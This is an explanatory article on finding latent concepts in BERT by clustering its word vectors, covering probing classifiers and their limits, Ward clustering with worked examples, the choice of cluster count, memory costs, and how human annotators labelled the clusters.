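# Finding latent concepts in BERT without labels, and what they show about language model representations

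## BERT's word representations and the idea of a latent concept

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It reads a text and turns each word into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which other programs can use to classify the text, find names in it or answer questions about it. BERT was not explicitly taught what a noun is, or that Munich and Hamburg are both cities, yet its vectors carry much information of this kind. Researchers have tried for years to find out how much, and in what form. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues introduced one method in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022). They group the vectors by similarity alone, without any labels, and then look at which words are in each group. They call these groups latent concepts.

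### How BERT represents a word

Most of this work uses BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. It has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which makes it tiny by present standards. Text is split into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, with common words kept whole and rarer ones broken into several pieces. Each piece starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two input sentences. Each layer then recomputes every vector using information from all positions, to the left and to the right, and passes the results to the next layer.

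Devlin and colleagues trained the network mainly to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the pieces in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusted the parameters until the network could predict the original pieces well from the final vectors at those positions. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion). Neither task uses grammar labels or dictionary entries, so if the vectors reflect grammar and meaning, it is either because these help the network predict missing words or because they are a by-product of training.

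Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so that every sense of "bank" had to share it. BERT's vectors depend on the sentence. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrates this with "dog" in two sentences, one about a panda dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A fixed-vector method has one "dog" for both, and BERT has two. The vector that a model computes at a given layer for one occurrence of a word in one sentence is a *contextual representation*. BERT-base yields twelve of them for each occurrence, plus the input vector, which depends on the word and its position but not on its neighbours. (Where a word breaks into pieces, researchers merge the vectors of the pieces.)

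Ethayarajh compared each word's vectors across the sentences it appeared in and found that in BERT they become less similar from the lower layers to the upper ones. In every layer, a single fixed vector per word would capture, on average, less than 5% of the variation. This figure is corrected for the fact that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar. The most variable words included "the", "of" and "to", which hardly have separate senses. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vector varies because of the variety of contexts the word appears in, and that the model does not assign each word one of a short list of senses.

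If a word's representations spread out more or less continuously, a clustering algorithm has to draw boundaries somewhere, and some of them will come from the algorithm rather than the data. But two occurrences of the same word still resemble each other more than two different words do, so word identity strongly affects where a vector lies, and so how the vectors cluster.

### Probing classifiers, and two complaints about them

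Researchers usually use a *probing classifier*, or probe, to find out what such vectors contain. To test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, they run sentences whose words are already tagged (noun, past-tense verb and so on) through the model, collect the layer's vectors, and train a small classifier to predict each word's tag from its vector. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers for each possible tag and picks the tag with the highest score. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about parts of speech.

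*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 work on fixed word vectors. The method has since become very popular. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntactic knowledge in language models, counts 147 studies that used it.

Dalvi and colleagues object that a probe can only find categories the researcher chose in advance. Suppose a model represents the names of ice-hockey teams separately from all other names. A part-of-speech probe would correctly label them as proper nouns, but it wouldn't reveal that the model groups them separately. Dalvi and colleagues add that the choice of categories lets human bias into the interpretation, since a model may seem to organise language along grammatical lines only because researchers tested no other categories.

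The other complaint is that a probe with enough capacity and training examples might learn the tagging task on its own, using the vectors only to identify the words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb", whatever the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They took the same sentences and the same 45 part-of-speech tags, but drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. These random tags follow no linguistic rule at all, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Subtracting the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one gives what they call *selectivity*.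 A high value means that the probe does well on real grammar and badly on nonsense. They ran the test on ELMo, a slightly older contextual model, with these results for its first layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

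The probes have nearly the same accuracy on real tags. The large probe also reaches 92.8% on random tags, so its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence about the representations. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. The choice of measure also changes conclusions about layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

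*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of control tasks. It argues that these tasks reward pure memorisation because they make "love" always a noun or always a verb, when in natural language it can be both. It proposes instead comparing the information in a representation with the information left after some function has transformed it. Belinkov reports that later work found the two approaches almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

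*Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the worry about word identity again, this time for grammatical categories, which a probe might predict only because they correlate with particular words. A regression in *The Grammar of Transformers* suggests that the risk is greatest for part of speech and other lexical properties, where reported accuracy scores are higher than for argument structure and negation. Lexical properties are also the easiest to memorise word by word, though the regression cannot show whether that is why the scores are higher.

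### From neighbouring words to latent concepts

Clustering groups vectors without training a classifier on labels, so it cannot memorise labels and is not limited to predefined categories. It does require some reason to think that closeness between vectors is meaningful.

Evidence that the geometry of word vectors reflects grammatical form as well as topic is older than BERT. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained fixed word vectors on billions of words of news and found that "France" lay near "Italy" and other countries. Words can also be similar in several ways at once. "Big" relates to "biggest" as "small" relates to "smallest", and the offset between the vectors is roughly the same in both pairs. When the vectors are well trained, subtracting the vector for "big" from that for "biggest" and adding the vector for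 "small" gives a point whose nearest word is "smallest".

The main reference for BERT is Coenen, Reif and colleagues' *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). They built a tool that takes a word, fetches 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it, runs them through BERT-base and plots the word's vectors in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed well-separated clusters for three of its meanings. Within one cluster, the points lay along a kind of scale according to how many people had died.

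A two-dimensional plot of 768-dimensional data can mislead, so they also ran a numerical test. For each dictionary sense in a labelled corpus, they averaged the BERT vectors of its occurrences, then assigned each new occurrence the sense with the closest average. This scored 71.1 on F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, against 64.8 for always guessing the most frequent sense and 70.1 for ELMo. It was the best published result at the time, but only about six points above the guessing baseline. The result supports the claim that senses occupy different regions. It is weaker evidence that an algorithm without labels would find those regions, because the test used labels to locate each sense.

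Coenen and colleagues also suggest that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces of the same vector space. If so, the ordinary distance between two vectors combines both, and vectors may be grouped together because of similar grammar, similar meaning, or both.

From observations like these Dalvi and colleagues take their hypothesis, that the groupings represent what the model has learned about language. They define a concept, loosely by their own account, as "a group of words that are meaningful", by which they mean that some linguistic relation ties the words together. The relation can be of several kinds:

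- lexical, to do with the form of the word on the page: words that begin with "anti"
- morphological, to do with grammatical form: verbs in the first person singular
- syntactic, to do with place in the sentence: words that occur in a certain position
- semantic, to do with meaning: names of ice-hockey teams

The definition does not specify who decides whether a group is meaningful, but in the original scheme human annotators do. A cluster starts as a candidate, becomes a discovered latent concept if the annotators find a linguistic meaning in it, and counts as uninterpretable if they find none. Usage has been looser in practice. The founding paper also describes some latent concepts as uninterpretable, and Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, apply their term "encoded concept" to every cluster. It is safest to read "latent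 concept" as the cluster itself and to look separately for evidence that anyone could interpret it.

Finding that BERT's vectors form a cluster does not by itself show that BERT has the corresponding concept, or that BERT uses it. A clustering algorithm set to stop at 1,000 groups will return 1,000 groups even if its input is random numbers. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (2020), which had already sorted BERT's vectors into 50 clusters, points out that without labels, nobody knows beforehand what the clusters mean.

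Calling a cluster interpretable means that someone has looked at its members and named what they share. Interpretability therefore depends partly on the people looking, who may see a pattern that played no part in forming the cluster or miss one that did. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may group words by a relation that humans do not grasp.

Neither clustering representations nor naming the clusters shows whether the model *uses* a concept. A network can encode information that no later step uses. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the representations.

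In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the clustering work among concept-based methods, which they say typically establish correlations. The survey's senior advisers include Hassan Sajjad, a co-author of the founding paper. Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention, in which researchers remove the information from the vector and see whether the output changes. A change suggests that the model relied on the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else, but no change proves little, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

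### The category schemes that researchers compare clusters with

Putting a name to what a cluster's members have in common takes a vocabulary, and much of it comes from schemes that linguists and psychologists had drawn up for other purposes. Sajjad and colleagues call their categories *human-defined concepts*. Six schemes come up again and again:

- **Part-of-speech tags**, from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English: classes such as singular noun, plural noun or cardinal number.
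- **Semantic tags**, from the Parallel Meaning Bank: classes based on what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence, for instance the name of a person.
- **Chunking**, which cuts a sentence into short phrases. The tag B-NP marks a word that opens a noun phrase.
- **CCG supertags**, from combinatory categorial grammar, which record what a word combines with. In "in the US", the word "in" gets the tag PP/NP because it takes a noun phrase on its right and makes a prepositional phrase.
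- **WordNet**, a lexical database that organises words by meaning, with groups such as nouns for food or for plants.
- **LIWC** (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that psychologists use to sort vocabulary into categories such as family or religion.

Part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags depend on the sentence, so "walk" can be a noun in one place and a verb in another. WordNet and LIWC are used here as word lists, so a word has the same entries wherever it appears. The researchers also use simple surface properties, such as capital letters, suffixes, shared letter sequences and being the first word of a sentence.

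These schemes reintroduce the predefined categories that Dalvi and colleagues objected to, but only at the labelling stage. Clustering is finished before any labels are applied, so researchers can still examine a group that matches none of the schemes, whereas a probe would never have produced that group. Sajjad and colleagues therefore present clustering as a complement to probing.

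## From sentences to clusters

The 2022 procedure turns a file of news sentences into 1,000 groups of words for each layer of BERT. Dalvi and colleagues sampled the sentences, chose which word occurrences to keep, ran the text through the model, merged the vectors of word pieces, and clustered the results one layer at a time. Each step involved choices, and some of them limit which concepts the procedure can find.

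### Which words go in

The sentences come from a corpus of 2018 news articles that WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, makes available. The corpus has 359 million tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks). Dalvi and colleagues drew 250,000 sentences at random, about 5 million tokens, and kept about 210,000 of those tokens. They wanted a large collection covering many subjects, but their clustering algorithm needs too much memory for that.

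By their account, the filter discarded words that occur only once in the sample, closed-class words (small fixed sets such as prepositions, pronouns and articles), and tokens "with a frequency higher than 10". Sajjad and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, used the same corpus and the same number of sentences but describe nearly the opposite filter. They dropped words that occur fewer than 10 times and kept at most 10 occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 different words with 10 occurrences each. As described, the first filter removes a common word like "government" and keeps a rare surname, while the second does the reverse.

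The phrase in the founding paper could be loose wording for "occurrences beyond the tenth", in which case common words would stay in. The counts are evidence against this. If 25,000 words in a sample of this size occur at least ten times, keeping ten occurrences of each gives 250,000, even before adding the words seen two to nine times. There are too few closed-class words for their removal to bring the total down to 210,000. The literal reading therefore fits better. But one of the clusters that annotators later labelled consists of names of months, and "January" must occur far more than ten times in 5 million tokens of news. The code behind the original clusters might settle the matter, but the web page for the dataset, *BERT Concept Net*, lists it as coming "soon". The page belongs to the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where most of the team worked.

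In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) tried a filter that they call similar to the 2022 one, but its limits are much wider. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), which uses the clustering method as a baseline, uses yet another filtering rule.

| Description | Words kept | Occurrences of each |
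|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | open-class, seen 2 to 10 times | all |
| Sajjad and colleagues, main sample | seen 10 times or more | 10 |
| Sajjad and colleagues, second sample | seen 2 to 10 times | not specified |
| Hawasly and colleagues, filter test | seen 5 to 1,000 times | all |
| *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* | seen 5 times or more | up to 20, at random |

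Each of these filters hides some of what BERT represents. Removing closed-class words prevents clusters of prepositions or pronouns from appearing, however clearly BERT separates them. The founding study therefore leaves out words such as "the" and "of", whose vectors Ethayarajh found to be among those that vary most with context. When researchers compare clusters with grammatical tags, the exclusion also leaves the preposition tag with no words to match.

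A cap on occurrences mainly hides rare uses of common words. If a sense accounts for 5% of a word's uses, a random sample of ten occurrences has about a 60% chance of containing no examples of it (0.95 to the tenth power). Samples that do include the sense will usually contain only one example. That example cannot form a cluster with other uses of the word in the same sense, though it may join other words with a similar meaning.

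Dropping common words raises the share of rare words in the sample, and many rare words in news are names. Sajjad and colleagues noticed this in their second sample, which had a large share of proper nouns. Many of the clusters that annotators labelled in the founding study are groups of people or places. There may be so many of these partly because of the filter and partly because news often mentions people such as footballers and politicians, rather than because BERT represents names in a special way.

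Hawasly and colleagues measured the effect of a frequency filter on a different model, Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, using a different clustering algorithm. They clustered the vectors from layer 20 twice, once with all the words and once without those that occur fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter halved the data. The share of part-of-speech tags with at least one matching cluster fell from 55.56% to 28.89%, and the share of clusters that matched some tag fell from 27.50% to 22.17%. They read this as evidence that concept discovery needs large amounts of data. Another explanation is that the filter removed the words needed to match certain tags. Tags such as "determiner" or "modal verb" cover a handful of very common words, so an upper limit on frequency can delete nearly all the examples of a tag. Removing the same amount of data at random would separate the two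 explanations.

### One vector per word

The Moses tokenizer, a standard program, first splits each sentence into words and punctuation marks, which BERT's own tokenizer then turns into word pieces. BERT processes the whole sentence, and the researchers apply the filter only afterwards, to choose which vectors to keep. Words such as "the" and "of" therefore still influence the vectors of their neighbours, even where the filter excludes them from the clusters. The model is BERT-base-cased, which distinguishes capital from small letters, so "Mothers" and "mothers" are different inputs.

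When a word has several pieces, Dalvi and colleagues average the pieces' vectors number by number at each layer. If a word had two pieces with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 0), the word would get (2, 2). This is a common choice. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which looks for word senses and broader concepts in the larger version of BERT, also averages pieces. Averaging gives each occurrence of a word one point in the space, so a long surname counts no more than a short word.

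At the embedding layer, which holds the context-free input vectors, averaging the vectors of a word's pieces may make words cluster because of their spelling alone. Two words that share one of their two pieces share half of what goes into their averages, apart from the contribution of position. Dalvi and colleagues attribute the many spelling-based clusters in the lowest layers to the splitting of words into pieces. Rare words are split more often than common ones, so a filter that keeps rare words probably strengthens the effect.

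The result is a table with about 210,000 rows, one per occurrence, and 768 columns. The embedding layer and each of the 12 layers above it have their own table, and the researchers cluster each table separately. An occurrence of "housekeeping" therefore belongs to 13 clusters, one per table. The procedure doesn't link clusters across layers, so cluster 17 in layer 5 has no connection with cluster 17 in layer 6. Following a concept up through the layers requires matching the clusters afterwards.

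### How the algorithm merges clusters

Agglomerative clustering starts with every occurrence in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges two clusters until K remain. Ward's criterion selects the two. It measures the spread of a cluster by adding up the squared distances of its members from their mean. A merger can only increase the total spread or leave it unchanged, and the algorithm always makes the merger that increases it least. If A and B are clusters with |A| and |B| members, the increase is

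cost(A, B) = |A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between the means of A and B)²

*ELKI* (2019), which describes an open-source library for data analysis, gives this form and shows that it equals the spread of the combined cluster minus the spreads of the two separate clusters.

A small example with invented vectors of two numbers shows the algorithm at work. Four of the five occurrences are decimal numbers, written here with the next word to show the context:

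- "9.6 percent" at (0, 0)
- "2.4 percent" at (0, 2)
- "9.6 billion" at (4, 0)
- "2.4 billion" at (4, 2)
- "tallest" at (20, 0)

For two single occurrences the fraction in the formula is 1/2, so the cost is half the squared distance. The two percentages lie 2 apart and cost 2 to merge. "9.6 percent" and "9.6 billion" lie 4 apart and would cost 8, although the number is the same in both. The algorithm makes these mergers:

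| Step | Merger | Calculation | Cost | Clusters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "9.6 percent" with "2.4 percent" | 1/2 × 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | "9.6 billion" with "2.4 billion" | 1/2 × 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | the percentages with the sums of money | 1 × 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | all the decimals with "tallest" | 4/5 × 325 | 260 | 1 |

Steps 1 and 2 increase the within-cluster sum of squares by the same amount, so their order is arbitrary. Before step 3, the means of the two pairs are (0, 1) and (4, 1), which are 4 apart. Merging the sums of money with "tallest" then would have increased the within-cluster sum of squares by about 171. In step 4, the mean of the decimals is (2, 1), and its squared distance from (20, 0) is 18² + 1², or 325.

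With K = 3, the algorithm stops after step 2, and percentages and money are separate clusters. With K = 2, it merges them into a single cluster of decimals. The example imitates a real case in BERT's last layer, where Dalvi and colleagues found one cluster of decimals used as percentages and another of decimals used for money. The two were siblings, meaning the algorithm would have merged them with each other if it had continued far enough. They conclude that BERT groups decimals together by form and then divides them by meaning. The tree contains both levels, but the researcher's choice of K determines whether a list of BERT's concepts has one entry for decimals or two.

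The fraction in the formula also matters because it grows with cluster size. It is 1/2 for two single occurrences and 50 for two clusters of 100 members each. The formula therefore gives the same value for merging two single occurrences 10 units apart as for merging two clusters of 100 whose means are 1 unit apart. Ward's criterion discourages merging large clusters and tends to absorb isolated points early, so a small cluster may consist of words that had nothing nearer to join. Cluster sizes still vary considerably. Hawasly and colleagues ran the algorithm on between 222,000 and 245,000 occurrences with K = 600, so the mean cluster size must be at least 370. They report a median of 275 words per cluster and a long tail of much larger clusters.

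The formula is correct only for squared distances. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011), a paper on how different programs implement the criterion, warns that using ordinary distances in a version written for squared ones can produce a very different tree. Dalvi and colleagues specify squared distances. Hawasly and colleagues mention plain Euclidean distance with the scikit-learn library, which may still be consistent with the formula because some programs take ordinary distances and square them internally, as ELKI usually does.

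The algorithm never undoes a merger. The best merger at one step may rule out a better grouping later, so the final 1,000 clusters may not be the best possible division into 1,000. An advantage is that the divisions for different K are nested, so every cluster at K = 1,000 lies entirely within one cluster at K = 600.

### Choosing K

Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by trial. With too few clusters, many would have more than 1,000 tokens and mix unrelated words, and with too many, a large number would contain fewer than five different words. Sajjad and colleagues tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200. For a sample of 210,000 tokens, 200 clusters would average 1,050 tokens each, which is already over the 1,000-token limit, and 1,600 clusters would average 131.

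Very small clusters also distort the comparison with linguistic categories. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great", which counts as a perfect match for the adjective tag because both words are adjectives. Thousands of such pairs would score very well but reveal little, so K cannot be chosen only to maximize the number of matches.

The researchers also tried two standard methods for finding K from the data. The elbow method plots the total spread within clusters against K. This total always falls as K rises, and reaches zero when every point is its own cluster, so the method looks for a bend after which further clusters bring little improvement. The silhouette method compares, for each point, the average distance to the other members of its own cluster (a) with the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster (b), and scores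 the point as (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A point that is alone in its cluster scores 0. The best K is the one with the highest average. On the five invented points the two methods give these values:

| K | Total spread within clusters | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | undefined |
| 2 | 20 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both point to K = 2, which separates decimals from "tallest". The distinction between percentages and money is real in these data, but the two groups lie close together, so separating them lowers the silhouette score, which is highest for a few widely spaced groups.

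Sajjad and colleagues report that the silhouette score for BERT was highest at K = 10, which gives an average of 25,000 occurrences per cluster in their sample. The elbow curve kept falling without a bend. They consider both results unreliable because the first gives too few clusters and the second too many. The results could also mean that BERT's vectors have a few broad divisions and, within these, no level of detail that stands out. If so, their choice of 1,000 clusters reflects how fine a division they wanted to look at. They say that 1,000 may not be the optimal value.

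Other studies have stopped merging clusters at different points. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, had the same trouble with both methods and settled on 600 clusters, which Hawasly and colleagues adopted. The baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses 400. *To Word Senses and Beyond* avoids a fixed K by stopping when the next merger would exceed a set distance. On the invented points, any limit between 2 and 16 would give three clusters and any between 16 and 260 would give two, so the researcher still has to choose the distance limit.

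Sajjad and colleagues repeated their comparison with linguistic categories using 600 clusters instead of 1,000, and the trends from layer to layer remained largely the same. Durrani and colleagues report the same for their own experiments. This is reassuring about the trends, but it is a mild test. The algorithm gets from 1,000 clusters to 600 by making 400 more mergers, which can involve at most 800 of the original clusters. At least 200 clusters are therefore identical in both divisions and the rest are unions of the original ones, so very different trends would have been surprising.

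The second sample of Sajjad and colleagues is a better test. It consists of words seen 2 to 10 times, while the main sample has words seen 10 times or more, so the two vocabularies hardly overlap. The trends were again largely similar, although the curves for the two word lists, WordNet and LIWC, differed slightly, which the researchers attributed to the many proper nouns. The broad patterns across layers therefore do not depend on which of the two filters is used, which makes the conflicting descriptions of the filter less worrying.

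These checks all concern how the number of clusters that match a category rises and falls from layer to layer, relative to its own maximum. They do not test whether particular clusters reappear, so claims about single concepts need separate checks. For example, a cluster of decimals used for money could vanish at K = 600, or in a sample with few decimals, without visibly changing the overall pattern.

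### Why the method needs so much memory

To find the cheapest merger, the algorithm has to know the cost of every possible one. After each merger it also needs the costs between the new cluster and all the others. Programs usually compute these from costs they have already stored, with an update formula that *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* traces to a 1969 paper by Wishart. If A and B have just merged, the cost of joining them to a third cluster C is

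cost(A∪B, C) = [(|A| + |C|) cost(A, C) + (|B| + |C|) cost(B, C) − |C| cost(A, B)] / (|A| + |B| + |C|)

In the example, the merge distance from "9.6 billion" is 8 to "9.6 percent" and 10 to "2.4 percent", and the distance between the two percentages is 2. After the percentages merge, the distance from "9.6 billion" to the pair is (2 × 8 + 2 × 10 − 1 × 2) / 3, or about 11.3. The program calculates this from the earlier distances without going back to the vectors, which saves a good deal of arithmetic when each vector has 768 numbers, but it has to store a distance for every pair.

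For 200,000 occurrences, a full table of pairs has 40 billion entries, which fill 320 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, a common size for a number. The vectors themselves would take little more than 1 gigabyte. Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 gigabytes, so the table accounts for most of it. Half the table would be enough in principle, because the entry for merging A with B is the same as the entry for merging B with A, but a program that makes a working copy of the half-table uses the full amount again.

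Measured memory use agrees with this estimate. Hawasly and colleagues recorded peaks of 371 to 450 gigabytes when they clustered between 222,000 and 245,000 vectors. Full tables for that many vectors would take 394 to 480 gigabytes, or 367 to 447 if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, as it does in many memory tools. Each run took ten to fourteen hours of processor time, and a study of all the layers needs thirteen runs.

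The table grows with the square of the number of vectors, so doubling the number of occurrences quadruples the memory needed. A table for all 5 million tokens in the sampled sentences would take about 200 terabytes, which is why the researchers had to discard 23 of every 24 tokens before clustering.

Dalvi and colleagues considered other rules for merging clusters, such as single linkage, which uses the distance between the closest members of two clusters, and average linkage, which uses the average distance between their members. They decided against these because each makes its own assumptions about how the space is structured and how noisy the data are. Sajjad and colleagues mention using principal component analysis to replace each vector's 768 numbers with a smaller set that preserves most of the variation. They rejected it because it might lose information and they wanted to stay close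 to the original space. It would not have saved much memory either, because the table has one entry for each pair of occurrences and takes 320 gigabytes whether the vectors have 768 numbers or 50.

Ward's criterion does not require the table. Its value for a merger depends only on the sizes and means of the two clusters, so a program could recompute it when needed, though this would take more computing time. Later work has mostly replaced the algorithm with K-Means or vector quantization, which compare each vector with a limited set of centres instead of with every other vector.

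## What the clusters contain, according to human annotators and language models

The clusters have no names, so Dalvi and colleagues had three annotators name them. Because annotation is expensive, they used only BERT's last layer and randomly picked 279 of its 1,000 clusters for the annotators to examine.

### What the annotators did

The annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger letters, along with the news sentences the words came from. They decided whether the cluster was meaningful and, in many cases, whether it would still be meaningful after merging with its sibling. They could answer yes, no, or "don't know or can't judge". According to the instructions, a group is meaningful if its words are similar in meaning, grammar or form.

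An annotator who answered yes also had to name the group, using either a label from an earlier round or a new one. Labels run from general to specific, as in "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a cluster can have several. Dalvi and colleagues describe a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence. It would get four labels, for German origin, football, first names and sentence position.

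The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) meaningful. The sample was random, so the share for the whole layer is probably between 84% and 90%. Of the 279 clusters, 187 had a sibling among the 1,000, and for 142 of these (75.9%) the cluster and its sibling together also made a meaningful group. The other 92 presumably had no sibling because the algorithm would next have merged each of them with a group of two or more clusters.

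These percentages are hard to judge because Dalvi and colleagues report no control, such as annotators' answers for random groups of words or for clusters made from a simpler kind of vector. Random groups would surely have scored far below 87%, but clusters of fixed word vectors might have done quite well, since those vectors also place countries near other countries. The sibling question is even easier to satisfy, because siblings are close together by construction and two groups of surnames always combine into a larger group of surnames.

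In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) describe the web platform they built for this kind of annotation. It includes a Google search for unfamiliar words and suggests labels that a program derives from linguistic tags. They write that six linguists annotated BERT's clusters, but the founding paper reports three. Both numbers could be right if three of the six judged each cluster.

It is also unclear whether the original annotators saw suggested labels. A few published labels hint that they did. For instance, one cluster of fictional characters also has the label "WORDNET:noun.person", which looks like the output of a program. If the annotators saw suggestions, some labels are ones they merely accepted, which is weaker evidence than if they had come up with the labels themselves.

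### How far they agreed

Dalvi and colleagues resolved disagreements in a consolidation step. To measure agreement they use Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance matters because most of the clusters counted as meaningful. Two people who each said yes to a random 87.1% of the clusters would still agree on about 77.5% of them (0.871² + 0.129²).

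| Question | Observed agreement | Average kappa | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster meaningful? | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Does it form a meaningful group with its sibling? | 82.1% | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

Dalvi and colleagues call this substantial agreement between annotators. However, the detailed table in their appendix compares each annotator with the consolidated answers, not with the other annotators. The annotators' answers went into the consolidated ones, so the agreement values are probably higher than a comparison of two annotators would give.

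How much higher depends on how the consolidation worked. If it was a majority vote on yes-or-no answers, at most one of the three annotators could be outvoted on any cluster. Each annotator differed from the consolidated answer on about 8.3% of the clusters, so any two annotators would have differed from each other on about 16.6%, which gives a kappa of only about 0.26. The true kappa may well be higher. QCRI lists consolidation among the annotation projects on its platform, which suggests that people judged the clusters again instead of counting votes. Two annotators could then sometimes agree with each other and differ from the final answer.

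The 8.3% amounts to about 23 clusters per annotator, which is large compared with the 36 that ended up classed as uninterpretable. A single annotator's share of meaningful clusters could in principle have been from 79% to 95%. So most of the clusters are meaningful to most annotators, but which ones count as uninterpretable depends a good deal on the annotator.

The agreement figures also cover only the yes-or-no answers. Two annotators who both found a cluster meaningful may have named it differently, and Dalvi and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed on names. Most of their conclusions about what BERT has learned depend on these names.

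### The labels

The annotation produced 174 different labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and 1 syntactic. (One sentence in the appendix gives a total of 183, but the labels listed there add up to 174.) For several reasons, these counts are poor evidence that BERT's last layer sorts words almost entirely by meaning.

The annotators had instructions to look for meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. The worked example is a cluster of two-digit numbers with the recommended label "semantic:number", although two-digit numbers resemble each other at least as clearly in form. Eleven of the 152 semantic labels are for kinds of number. If the annotators had classified these by form instead, the number of lexical labels would have doubled.

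The number of labels of each type also differs from the number of clusters of that type. English has few parts of speech but an open-ended range of topics, so clusters that share a topic keep needing new labels, while clusters of adverbs reuse the same one. The only syntactic label, for words that begin a sentence, applies to at least ten clusters. Some of the semantic labels nearly duplicate each other. The list has both "europe:france" and "french" as origins, and both "germany" and "germany_related".

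About half of the semantic labels fall into four groups: places of origin (29), sport and other entertainment (27, including 16 for sport), numbers (11), and general labels for named people, places and organisations (11). These counts fit a sample of news text in which the filter probably favoured rare words.

### Finer distinctions than a tagger makes

The annotation supports Dalvi and colleagues' case against fixed categories. The annotators found separate clusters for actors, for footballers, and for surnames from Germany or the Indian subcontinent, whereas a standard name tagger labels all of these names only as persons.

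Another case is the split of the decimals into percentages and sums of money, all of which a part-of-speech tagger tags as cardinal numbers. Dalvi and colleagues read the split as a division by meaning, but the two clusters may simply reflect which words stand beside the number. Besides labelling the money cluster "money_figure", the annotators noted that its numbers come after a currency symbol and before a word ending in "-illion". BERT learned by predicting words from their neighbours, so its vector for "9.6" is likely to contain information about whether "percent" or "billion" comes next. The clusters cannot show whether BERT also distinguishes proportions from prices by meaning. One could test this with sentences that make clear a number is a price without using a currency symbol or "billion".

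Dalvi and colleagues also write that BERT separates animals into land, sea and flying groups. The published labels include only land animals and sea animals. QCRI illustrates the dataset with a cluster of birds labeled "land_animal", so the flying group probably exists but under the wrong name. The published examples of sea animals are salmon, shellfish, trout, catfish, crabs, eel, herring, octopus, oysters, snail and squid. People eat all of these, and trout and catfish often live in fresh water. "Seafood" would fit the list about as well as "sea animals", and if it is the better label, BERT may group these words by how people use the animals rather than by where they live. Knowing whether the cluster contains whales and dolphins would help to decide between the two labels, but neither is among the published examples.

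Many clusters have members that share several properties. Dalvi and colleagues call these clusters multi-faceted. One consists of hyphenated adjectives, and another of superlatives ending in "-est". Such properties often occur together in language. In a news text, nearly every word ending in "-est" is a superlative, and nearly every capitalised word in the middle of a sentence is a name. The annotators therefore cannot tell which property brought the words together. If a cluster contains "biggest" and "tallest", the reason could be spelling, grammar, or both. A cluster that contained "best" and "worst" but not "forest" and "harvest" would suggest grammar.

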